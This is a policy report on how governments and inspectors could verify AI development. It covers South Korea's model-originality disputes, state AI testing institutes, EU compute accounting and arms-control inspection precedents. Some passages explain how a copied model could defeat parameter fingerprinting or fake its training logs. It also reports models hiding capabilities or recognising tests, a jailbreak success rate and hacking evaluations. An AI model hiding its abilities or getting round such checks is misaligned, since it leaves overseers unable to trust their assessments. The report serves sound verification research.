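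*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the total budget at about $350 million. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and shared them among the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on training data. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모* that the project's terms required the teams to give public agencies all the data they had acquired or prepared with this money. The agencies checked the data and published 1.56 trillion tokens of it. 최 mentions no similar duty to hand over training logs or checkpoints, which an inspector would need at least as much as the data.

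Benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities, count for 40 of 100 points, expert review for 35, and user trials for 25. A team that breaks the rule on training from scratch can lose its place whatever its score.

The ministry had said that a fine-tuned foreign model would not qualify, but Digital Today reports that some people in the industry complained that the ministry had no detailed criteria. Developers around the world reuse published designs and code, so a company can borrow a great deal from abroad and still start training from random parameters. It can also train the main part of a model from scratch and attach a smaller part that someone else trained.

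### Why unrelated models can look 96.8% alike

The five teams presented their models in public on 30 December. On New Year's Day, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, wrote online that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko had found that some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters were 96.8% similar, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

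A language model passes each token through a stack of layers as a list of numbers. A step called LayerNorm rescales this list so that the numbers don't grow or shrink too much, then multiplies each number by a parameter the model has learned. In both Solar and GLM, each LayerNorm step has 4,096 of these multipliers. They normally start at 1 and stay mostly positive during training.

Ko compared the multipliers using cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers, a and b, as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

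cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Lists of roughly equal positive numbers always have a high cosine similarity, because every product in the formula adds to the total. For example, (1.0, 0.8, 1.2) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though the second list is lowest where the first is highest.

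If the numbers in each list typically differ from their average by a fraction v, two unrelated lists will score about

1 ÷ (1 + v²)

A typical difference of 18% is enough to give a score of 96.8%. The score is therefore almost useless for judging copying unless one also knows what unrelated models score.

The Pearson correlation is a better measure. It subtracts each list's average before making the same comparison, so it measures whether the two lists rise and fall in the same places. For the short lists above, it is −0.5.

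Ko's own company, Sionic AI, later repeated the comparison with both measures and added as controls INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi, which Microsoft developed independently. The table gives the average results from the company's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*.

| Models compared | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
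| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tuned copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | None | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | None | 0.99 | 0.02 |

On Ko's original measure, Solar looked more like Microsoft's model than like the Chinese one. Chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.016 (1 ÷ √4,096) between lists of 4,096 numbers, so the last column shows no sign of a link between Solar and GLM. Layer position also made little difference. Solar's layer 10 scored 0.948 against GLM's layer 10 and 0.941 against GLM's layer 30. If Solar were a copy, the matching layers should have scored clearly higher.

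Sionic AI's revised analysis concluded that LayerNorm parameters alone cannot establish where a model came from. This conclusion is more convincing because the company had reason to support its chief executive's claim. Halving one of the multipliers and doubling the parameters it feeds into leaves the model's answers unchanged, so someone could easily defeat the test by disguising all the multipliers in a copied model, without any further training.

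Sionic AI recommends two published methods that examine more of the model. HuRef compares the directions of larger groups of parameters, which fine-tuning barely changes, and REEF compares how two models represent the same inputs internally. Both need the parameters of the suspected original, so investigators could not use either method to show that a developer had copied a model whose owner never released its parameters.

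### Upstage opens its records

Upstage answered with a public session in Seoul on 2 January. Digital Today reports that about 70 people from industry and government attended and some 2,000 watched online at once. Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, showed training logs and checkpoints and explained why cosine similarity was misleading. The company had also calculated the Pearson correlation and found no match, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*.

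The logs and checkpoints were the most relevant evidence. A model with random parameters gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability. Solar has 196,000 possible tokens, so if it was trained from scratch, its error should start near ln(196,000), or about 12.2, and fall over a long run. A fine-tuned copy of an existing model normally starts much lower. If the developer has given the copy a new vocabulary, its error may start high but should fall unusually fast. An engineer who has trained a model would recognise the difference at once, and would also expect the earliest checkpoints of a model trained from scratch to produce gibberish.

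One of Kim's weaker arguments was that the disputed parameters made up only 0.0004% of the model, so the other 99.9996% was completely different. The percentage is right, since two sets of 4,096 multipliers in each of 48 layers come to about 393,000 parameters out of 100 billion. Ko didn't examine the rest, but that doesn't show it differs, and the same tiny share of parameters was enough to identify INTELLECT-3 as a copy.

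Kim also compared the two models' vocabularies. They share about 80,000 tokens, which is 41% of Solar's vocabulary and 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary of about 150,000. Related models usually share more than 70%. Either figure suggests that Upstage built its own vocabulary, but a developer can replace a copied model's vocabulary and keep most of its other parameters.

By then Ko had deleted the original report and was instead claiming that Solar used most of GLM's training code. Upstage replied that it could not have copied this code because the major developers of open models do not publish their training code. Upstage had, however, used parts of Hugging Face's public code for running models, and it corrected the licence notice to credit the source.

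Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before checking the claim further. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* quotes Ko accepting that similar layer values alone could not show that two models shared parameters. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, thanked both sides on Facebook and praised the debate. Nobody appears to have repeated any of the training, which would have been a stronger check than reading the logs.

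### Naver's borrowed encoders

The ministry announced the first-round results on 15 January. It removed NC AI for having the lowest score and Naver Cloud for breaking the rule on originality. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) gives a translated record of the briefing.

Naver's model used encoders, which are separate networks that turn images or sound into numbers a language model can process. Naver had taken the encoders' parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. It had stated this in its technical report, so the government did not have to discover it. The dispute was about whether the rule allowed it.

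Naver argued that the language model was its own work and compared the vision encoder to an optic nerve. It also said that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small. The ministry replied that Naver explained this only after the evaluation had ended, and that the company had never asked beforehand whether foreign encoders were acceptable. Kan and colleagues report that the government didn't settle the rule until after the teams had submitted their models. It then decided that teams could use foreign designs but had to train even auxiliary parts themselves. Naver chose not to reapply, according to 비즈한국's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated*.

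Officials gave two explanations of the rule that do not quite match. They said a national model must start from newly initialised parameters that the team then trains. They also said that using an outside encoder was common practice, and the problem was that Naver had kept the encoder's parameters frozen. A team that trained a foreign encoder a little further would break the rule under the first explanation but perhaps not under the second. The ministry promised to make the standard more specific and to vary scores by the degree of training.

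Naver's disclosure made the ministry's job easy and led to the company losing its place. Other developers may conclude that they should describe their borrowing less clearly. An AI agreement would need to avoid this problem, for example by letting developers ask for a ruling before they train and by punishing concealment more heavily than a declared mistake.

SK Telecom faced milder criticism. Some people said its model, A.X K1, partly resembled one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. SK Telecom replied that the resemblance concerned code for running the model and had nothing to do with how it was trained. The ministry's experts reviewed the technical reports and found that SK Telecom and Upstage had designed and trained their models themselves. They criticised how the two companies had credited other people's work, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming, not as grounds for elimination.

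### The later rounds

With two teams gone, the ministry held an extra competition in February and added Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 staff. Officials then consulted the companies about clearer guidelines before the next round, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?*.

In August, ten outside experts reviewed the four remaining models. Three came from industry, five from universities and two from research institutes. They scored the models and checked that each met a minimum standard of originality, as 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and Motif was eliminated.

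Upstage's new model shows how hard it is to write such a standard. *Solar Open 2* has 250 billion parameters, and its developers copied about 2.3% of them, or nearly six billion, from the first Solar model before training began, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Upstage had trained the earlier model itself, so the copying did not make it dependent on a foreign developer. But the new model did not start entirely from random parameters, and its originality depends partly on whether the first Solar was original.

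In the August round, people in the industry also claimed that a US data company had offered the teams material that would raise their scores on particular benchmarks. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which runs one of the benchmarks, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation. The ministry said its experts had also found no unfairness. But Artificial Analysis received only the models' answers, according to a person in the industry cited in 서 (2026), *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*. Someone would have to examine the training data to find out what the teams had used.

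Motif objected to its elimination and asked for detailed scores and criteria. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis benchmark, while Upstage, the next best, had scored 37. The ministry explained that Motif had done less well on usability. Kan and colleagues found the expert and user assessments opaque, and noted that users knew which company had made each model. The experts may still have been right, but a foreign government would be even less willing than Motif to accept a finding without the reasons for it.

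Three teams remain, and the ministry expects to choose two in February 2027. In late November the head of the agency that manages the project said it was still trying to write criteria that every team could accept. The third round will keep the existing framework but include a deeper expert review, according to *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "독파모 평가 지적사항 해소 방안 논의 중"* (이, 2026).

South Korea therefore now has a recurring review that includes an originality check, which it did not have in January. It has not published a general method that other governments could use, specifying which records developers must keep, which comparisons the experts must run and how they should treat ambiguous results. The ministry renegotiates the criteria for each round, which lets it keep up with the technology but also gives the companies being examined a regular say in how they are examined.

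### Who had the skill to accuse, answer and judge

Companies did most of the technical work in the Solar dispute. Ko made the accusation, Upstage rebutted it, and a machine learning researcher at Kakao, another Korean technology company, independently wrote that Solar did not derive from GLM. Government officials attended the session, but the published accounts describe no analysis by them.

The statistical part of the argument required little experience training models. Anyone could download the models, and the decisive comparison used a formula from an introductory statistics course. Ko ran an AI company and still left out the control that would have exposed the error. A careful statistician who had never trained a model might have done better. Reading the training logs does require that experience, because the reader has to know what the first days of a genuine run look like.

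The ministry relied on outside experts for its formal decisions, and it may not have many to choose from. At a parliamentary hearing in October, an opposition lawmaker said that five of the eight experts who chose Motif had taken part in earlier assessments and that three of them had judged the first round, according to *독파모 평가위원 중복 논란 재점화…국감서 심사 공정성 도마* (김, 2026). The agency in charge has 7,521 evaluators registered across all its programmes, but 57% of them had not assessed anything in five years, so the size of the register does not guarantee that enough people can judge a large training run.

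The government also had former model builders in senior posts. Bae had led LG AI Research before becoming minister, and Ha Jung-woo, the presidential office's senior official for AI, had come from Naver. Their experience probably helped them follow the argument. But both of their former employers entered the tournament, and a foreign state would object to an inspector with such ties.

The national programme probably did not create this expertise. LG, SK Telecom and Naver had all trained language models before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and the Solar dispute broke out only five months after the ministry picked its teams. The programme did give Upstage chips and a training run to document, and it gave other engineers a reason to examine the resulting model. Its effect on the state's own skills is less clear. For example, the accounts of these checks show no role for South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

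So far the panels have judged one company that was accused on poor evidence and another that declared what it had done. Neither case shows whether the panels would catch a company that lied competently about how it trained its model. The ministry could test this by secretly including a model that wasn't trained from scratch among those that were.

### How a treaty inspection would differ

Upstage wanted people to see its records because it risked losing government support and its reputation, and it could clear its name by making the records public. It had already released its model's parameters, so outsiders could run their own comparisons. A state under suspicion might refuse to release its records or its model's parameters, and inspectors working under managed access would see much less than Upstage's audience did.

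Because the ministry funds the project and writes its rules, it also had the authority to remove Naver without proving anything to a court or another government. Naver and NC AI had ten days to object. International inspectors can report a violation, but they have no similar authority over a country, which may reject their report.

South Korea asked where a model's parameters came from, whereas most proposed AI agreements would ask how much computing a developer did. A genuine log of Solar's training could settle only the first question. The runs are also small by the standards of such agreements. Solar Open 2 uses 15 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives

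6 × (15 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²³ operations

This is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A panel that judged it would have gained little practice with the clusters that matter most to a treaty. The panel would also have had to decide whether to count the compute used to train the parameters copied from the first Solar. Inspectors checking a compute limit would face the same question whenever a developer built on an earlier model.

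A developer writes its own training logs, so it can fake them. Someone who had fine-tuned GLM could train a small model from scratch, record its error curve and adjust the numbers to look like those of a larger run. Making a matching series of checkpoints would be harder, but people watching a presentation on YouTube could not test them. The data centre's records are more difficult to fake. Upstage trained on chips that the government had rented from SK Telecom and Naver, so the operator should have its own record of how many chips the team used and for how long. Fine-tuning would normally have taken far less computing time. The operator was also Upstage's competitor and had no reason to cover for it, whereas the operator of a foreign data centre might work for the same government as the developer.

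## State-run AI testing institutes as a source of expertise

South Korea also has a government institute for testing AI models, but the ministry relied on other experts to decide whether its national models were original. Britain and ten other countries have set up such institutes since 2023, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Their staff test what a model can do, how easily someone can misuse it and whether its safeguards work, mostly by giving it tasks and recording what it does. Britain has the best-known institute but no national programme to train a frontier model, so its experience helps show whether a state has to train models before it can judge them.

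### What the institutes have to work with

The UK's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 and is part of the science and technology ministry. It lists a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Leading companies voluntarily let the institute test models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to require this.

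The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It also works through voluntary agreements, though with companies based in its own country. In September 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because the company had released the models' parameters. But CAISI could not learn from the tests how many chips DeepSeek had used, or what else those chips had been used for.

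The EU's AI Office has much stronger legal powers. It can demand information from developers, evaluate their models itself and fine them. It had 125 staff in late 2025, short of its target of 140, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The staff include lawyers and economists, and some work on promoting robotics and other uses of AI, so the number who can test a model is far below 125. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI developers wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit alone.

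Japan's institute belongs to a government agency that promotes information technology, South Korea's to a public electronics and telecommunications research institute, and Singapore's to Nanyang Technological University. All three started much smaller than the British one.

### The British test of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 the British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking. According to Milton, no other government body outside the United States received the model for safety testing.

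The testers first used capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. They gave it up to 50 million tokens per attempt and averaged the results of five attempts. The AI Security Institute reported that no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real attack requires many in sequence. The institute had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to do so. In later tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview took over this network in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security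 Institute.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models with confidence. If both had a true success rate of 45%, one would still beat the other by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on a well-protected company.

Britain's technology secretary said many countries wanted to learn from the country's AI Security Institute, Sandle reported for Reuters. According to the institute, it agreed in May to work more closely with its Australian counterpart, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use its free testing software, Inspect. Britain gained this influence by building good tests and getting early access to other people's models.

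### Builders hired from companies

Some of the people who run these tests have built models, though not for the British state. In mid-2026 the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, then chief technology officer, had instead led OpenAI's governance team, which worked on policy. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

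The British institute employs both people who have built AI and people who have only had long contact with builders, so its example can't settle whether judging AI well requires experience of building it. It does show that a government can hire builders without first paying for a national model.

Britain is also an unusually easy place to do this because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Milton writes that people from American developers come to serve a "tour of duty" in government and may then join British startups. A country with no such companies nearby would find this much harder, and a national model programme might be its only way to get people with similar experience.

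Staff who join for a tour of duty also move on. Leung became the institute's vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the institute had two new directors, who signed de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Frequent moves keep the institute's knowledge of the companies current, but an inspectorate needs some people who stay long enough to remember what a site looked like on the last visit.

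### Three joint tests

Nine countries and the EU formed an international network of AI testing institutes in November 2024. Its members have since run at least three joint tests, which allow a rough comparison between states with and without national models.

In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They looked at its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a given text. The exercise was a pilot to see whether different institutes could test the same model in a comparable way.

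*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes the second test, which Singapore led in February 2025. The participants gave two openly released models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. The prompts tested whether the models would reveal private information, help with crimes or reproduce copyrighted text, and whether users could get around their safeguards. Another AI model and human speakers of each language judged the answers.

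The safeguards and the AI judge both worked better in some languages than in others. A tester who could not read Telugu could not have noticed the judge's mistakes in that language. The participants also concluded that translators must adapt prompts to the local culture, because a literal translation may describe a threat or a fraud that nobody there would recognise. A Kenyan institute with no model of its own can contribute this kind of knowledge as well as any model builder.

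The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with software tools. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the half on cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to improve their methods and did not try to rank models.

| Government | Model building at home | Part in the joint tests |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No national frontier programme, but home to Google DeepMind | Helped run the first, joined the second, led half of the third |
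| Singapore | State programme that has adapted several foreign models | Helped run the first, led the second and half of the third |
| United States | The leading private developers | Helped run the first |
| Japan | Public model trained from scratch | Joined the second and third |
| South Korea | Several state-backed models trained from scratch | Joined the second and third |
| European Union | Funds a project to train open models | Joined the second and third |

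The governments with the most ambitious national programmes did not lead the tests. Japan's National Institute of Informatics, for example, led the training of a 172-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion tokens, using roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Switzerland, whose engineers trained Apertus and documented the work in detail, was not a founding member of the network.

However, leading an exercise shows interest and organisation but is only indirect evidence of skill. The institutes have never taken the same test under the same conditions to see which finds the most. With only six governments to compare, any pattern could also have several other causes.

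### Money, pay and language

Money is the most obvious of these causes. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, one attempt of 50 million tokens would cost $250, and five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $125,000. An institute with a small budget would have to stop the model earlier, and might then report that the model cannot do something it could have done with more time. The British institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

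Gardhouse and colleagues compare base pay for senior technical staff:

| Employer | Annual base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000, and sometimes over $724,000 |

On these figures, the best-paid EU specialists earn less than the lowest-paid British ones. The real gap is smaller, since EU officials pay no national income tax and many receive allowances. Gardhouse and colleagues also blame slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities. Training a European national model would change none of this, and engineers who had trained one could still earn several times as much at a company.

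Britain also shares a language with the American developers and has close intelligence ties with the United States. Both probably make it easier for a company to hand over an unreleased model. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre can help the institute judge how dangerous a hacking model is. Japan and South Korea are also American allies but don't have the same history of intelligence sharing.

### Access that depends on Washington

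In July 2026 the Trump administration was already deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In September the administration asked both developers not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies".

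It was also the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

The seventeen-day interruption did little harm, but it showed that a foreign government could cut off the British testers' supply of new models. Had it lasted, they could have kept studying released models, including Chinese ones, but not the newest American systems, which the institute exists to examine.

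A model from a national programme would have been a poor substitute for the ones the Americans withheld, because it would have been less capable. But the institute's testers could have examined every checkpoint, the training data and the logs, and questioned the engineers as often as they liked, which foreign companies rarely allow. South Korea's institute could do this now with the models its government pays for, if the ministry wrote such access into the companies' contracts.

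### What testers would still have to learn

A model that completes a task in a test has shown that it can do it, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have given it too few attempts, or the model may be hiding what it can do. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

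Examining a model's internal values can help testers detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read these values, caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The experimenters had access to the model's parameters and internal values, which independent testers usually lack. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish this work from site inspections, hardware security and compute records, which concern the equipment and people around a model.

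Institute staff would be most useful for confirming that the model a company tested is the one it later sells. This matters because later versions of the same model can change an institute's estimates, as the British institute noted after a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a network that no model had completed before. The institute's staff would know which tests to repeat when a company says it has only compressed a model or added a filter. They also run large models every day, which is useful experience for recomputing inference.

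Testing institutes' experience could lead them to infer too much about training compute from a model's performance. Outside estimates of the compute used to train Claude models were based partly on performance and were typically too high. If a state's model performs like a frontier model but the state declared much less compute than such models use, that is a good reason to visit a cluster, but the state may have used better data or training methods rather than hidden a training run.

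Testers have learned to suspect the model, which may behave well because it recognises a test. The developer usually helps them, since it asked for the test and wants a useful result. Treaty inspectors, however, would have to suspect the people who show them around. Capture-the-flag tests don't train anyone to notice an extra network cable, or to ask why a cluster drew full power on a day when it was logged as idle.

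The British institute has some skills closer to this. It employs security engineers to protect the unreleased models it handles, and their work includes checking where software and hardware came from and whether anyone has altered them. Engineers who can check the institute's own computers this way could help examine a monitoring device that a rival state proposed to install.

### How the EU checks training compute

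EU law already requires a developer to notify the AI Office if it expects a model in training to cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe two ways to calculate a model's training compute. The first multiplies the number of chips by their running time, maximum speed and average utilisation. The second works from the model's design and, for an ordinary language model, amounts to the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. A developer may also use another method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have followed the guidelines in good faith even if it actually used 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold of 10²⁵.

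Estimating a training run's operations from its hardware can give a very different answer from counting them from the model's design if the utilisation figure is wrong. The Apertus team considered 90 days on 4,096 chips a realistic schedule for a run like theirs. If the chips ran the whole time at the speed they reached when everything worked, the hardware method would give about 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the EU's threshold. The team's count from the model's design was 6.74 × 10²⁴. The difference comes from restarts and other lost time, so the hardware method works only if average utilisation includes the hours when the chips did no useful work.

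An official who asked for both calculations could use the gap between them as a check. A developer with a large gap would have to show logs of crashes and failed experiments, or admit to other work. Someone who had trained a large model would be much better at judging those explanations. The check is still limited because the chip count, the hours and the number of tokens all come from the developer.

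Under the AI Act, national market regulators can make unannounced visits to business premises, and the AI Office has similar powers to investigate the developers of the most capable models, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. But a legal right to enter a data centre is only useful if inspectors know what to look for, and the AI Office already struggles to hire enough people to test models. The Act also excludes AI used only for military purposes, which rivals would probably want a treaty to cover.

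South Korea faces a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the government set the compute threshold for extra safety duties at 10²⁶ operations. Upstage's latest national model used less than a hundredth of that, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fell below it. So Korean officials will get little practice checking declarations, and any they receive will probably come from an American company whose clusters they have never seen.

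### A verification team for Britain

In August 2026 Milton proposed that the British institute create an AI verification team, modelled on its existing teams that work on alignment and on attacking models' safeguards. The team would do its own research, fund and coordinate British groups, and represent the country in international discussions. Milton's own company, Amodo, would be an obvious partner, but the reasons for the proposal still deserve attention.

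Britain has no leading chip maker and few large data centres, so it needs another way to influence talks on AI. The institute knows how models work, and the National Cyber Security Centre knows how hostile states attack computers. A verification system needs both kinds of knowledge, and few governments have both in neighbouring departments. Milton also argues that officials who have worked on the technology would help British negotiators make better decisions. The field is so small that a £10 million project, less than a tenth of the extra money the institute received in October, would put Britain among the leaders.

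The first step would need no grants. The institute would review existing pilots, such as Amodo's in Sheffield, and could then try to defeat them by disguising a training job as inference. This would also be a good test of whether training models gives states expertise in verification, because it requires people who can train a model under awkward restrictions. The institute has a few staff who learned such skills at companies, and it could use the public supercomputer Isambard. Later, Milton would like the institute to host joint experiments with other governments, similar to those in 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests.

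In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri were still asking the institute to choose a research agenda. They suggest verification as one candidate, alongside ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions, and propose that the institute work with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. They think Britain could act as an honest broker because its institute belongs to neither AI superpower. They also warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff or turning it into a research funder. Milton's plan for grants would partly turn it into one.

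On 30 November the institute's directors told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promised that the institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, but the announcement does not provide for a verification team. Unless the standards specify which records a developer must keep and who may inspect them, the experts will mostly check models and documents that the developer chooses to provide.

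## Whether expert inspectors are trusted by those they inspect

Burnham wants independent experts to check AI developers, but a person's expertise may make others doubt their independence. An inspector who has trained large models may notice a false log that others would miss. The inspected state may still reject the finding because the inspector comes from a rival country, has worked for a competitor or might soon do so. An inspector therefore needs the competence to reach the right answer and enough credibility for the parties to the agreement to accept it.

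### What people in Virginia wanted from AI verifiers

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) whose participants rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. The paper doesn't give the scores or the number of participants, so it is unclear how far ahead expertise was. Gabriella Waters, who co-wrote the paper, directs the university centre that produced the survey, according to Virginia State University's *Center for Responsible AI (CRAI)*.

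The survey contributed to a study of domestic policy. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required the study, which concerns whether Virginia should have a framework for organisations that assess AI models and applications. The standards concern personal injury and property damage, not treaty compliance. Someone choosing an auditor for a product they may buy wants faults found, and has little reason to fear a very knowledgeable auditor. A government that admits foreign inspectors must also consider what they could do with what they learn.

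Smith, McKenzie and Jones warned that even expert verifiers are "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" if they see only what a developer chooses to show them. But an inspected state may restrict access most tightly for the most expert inspectors, because they would understand more of what they saw.

### Who supplies treaty inspectors

Arms control treaties are better evidence of whom governments will admit as inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. In bilateral treaties, the two states supplied the inspectors for 95% of the mechanisms, and an international institution did so for 4.9%. In multilateral treaties, institutions supplied them for 47.4%. These percentages fit 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38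 multilateral ones.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both countries built missiles and would have liked to see the other's designs, but the access was reciprocal, and inspectors at the gate learned much less than they would have on the production line.

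Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty, partly because states would find it harder to dismiss its findings as political. That is plausible, but their figures only cover which inspectors governments chose and don't measure whether governments believed the findings. Practical reasons may explain much of the pattern in these choices. Two states can easily arrange to visit each other, but a treaty with 100 members has 4,950 possible pairs.

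An agreement between the United States and China could follow the bilateral pattern even if other countries joined later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the two countries lead a coalition to limit AI training, with verification central because the parties do not trust each other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes even the current talks as vulnerable to concerns about intent, access and relative advantage. If Americans and Chinese inspected each other, many of the best-qualified inspectors would come from companies that compete directly.

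### What an expert could take home

In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the risk of espionage by inspectors at chemical plants would depend on how often they came, how much they could see, whether anyone would pay for the information, and what they already knew. The inside of a chemical plant is confusing to a newcomer, but a skilled engineer can deduce valuable information from how the equipment fits together.

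In an American trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, the organisers put a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant on the inspection team and asked him to find out as much as he could about its secrets. By looking around and reading records, he learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money. The result may overstate what an ordinary inspector could learn, because he had two and a half days for spying, no inspection duties and less supervision than the rest of the team.

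The Office of Technology Assessment expected treaty inspections to add only slightly to the espionage that companies already faced, because a thief would usually find it easier to hire or bribe an employee than to get an agent onto the right inspection team. No member state or plant operator had ever complained that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had leaked its trade secrets. The absence of complaints is reassuring but not conclusive, since a company may not suspect a theft until a competitor starts selling a similar product more cheaply, and even then may be unable to prove it.

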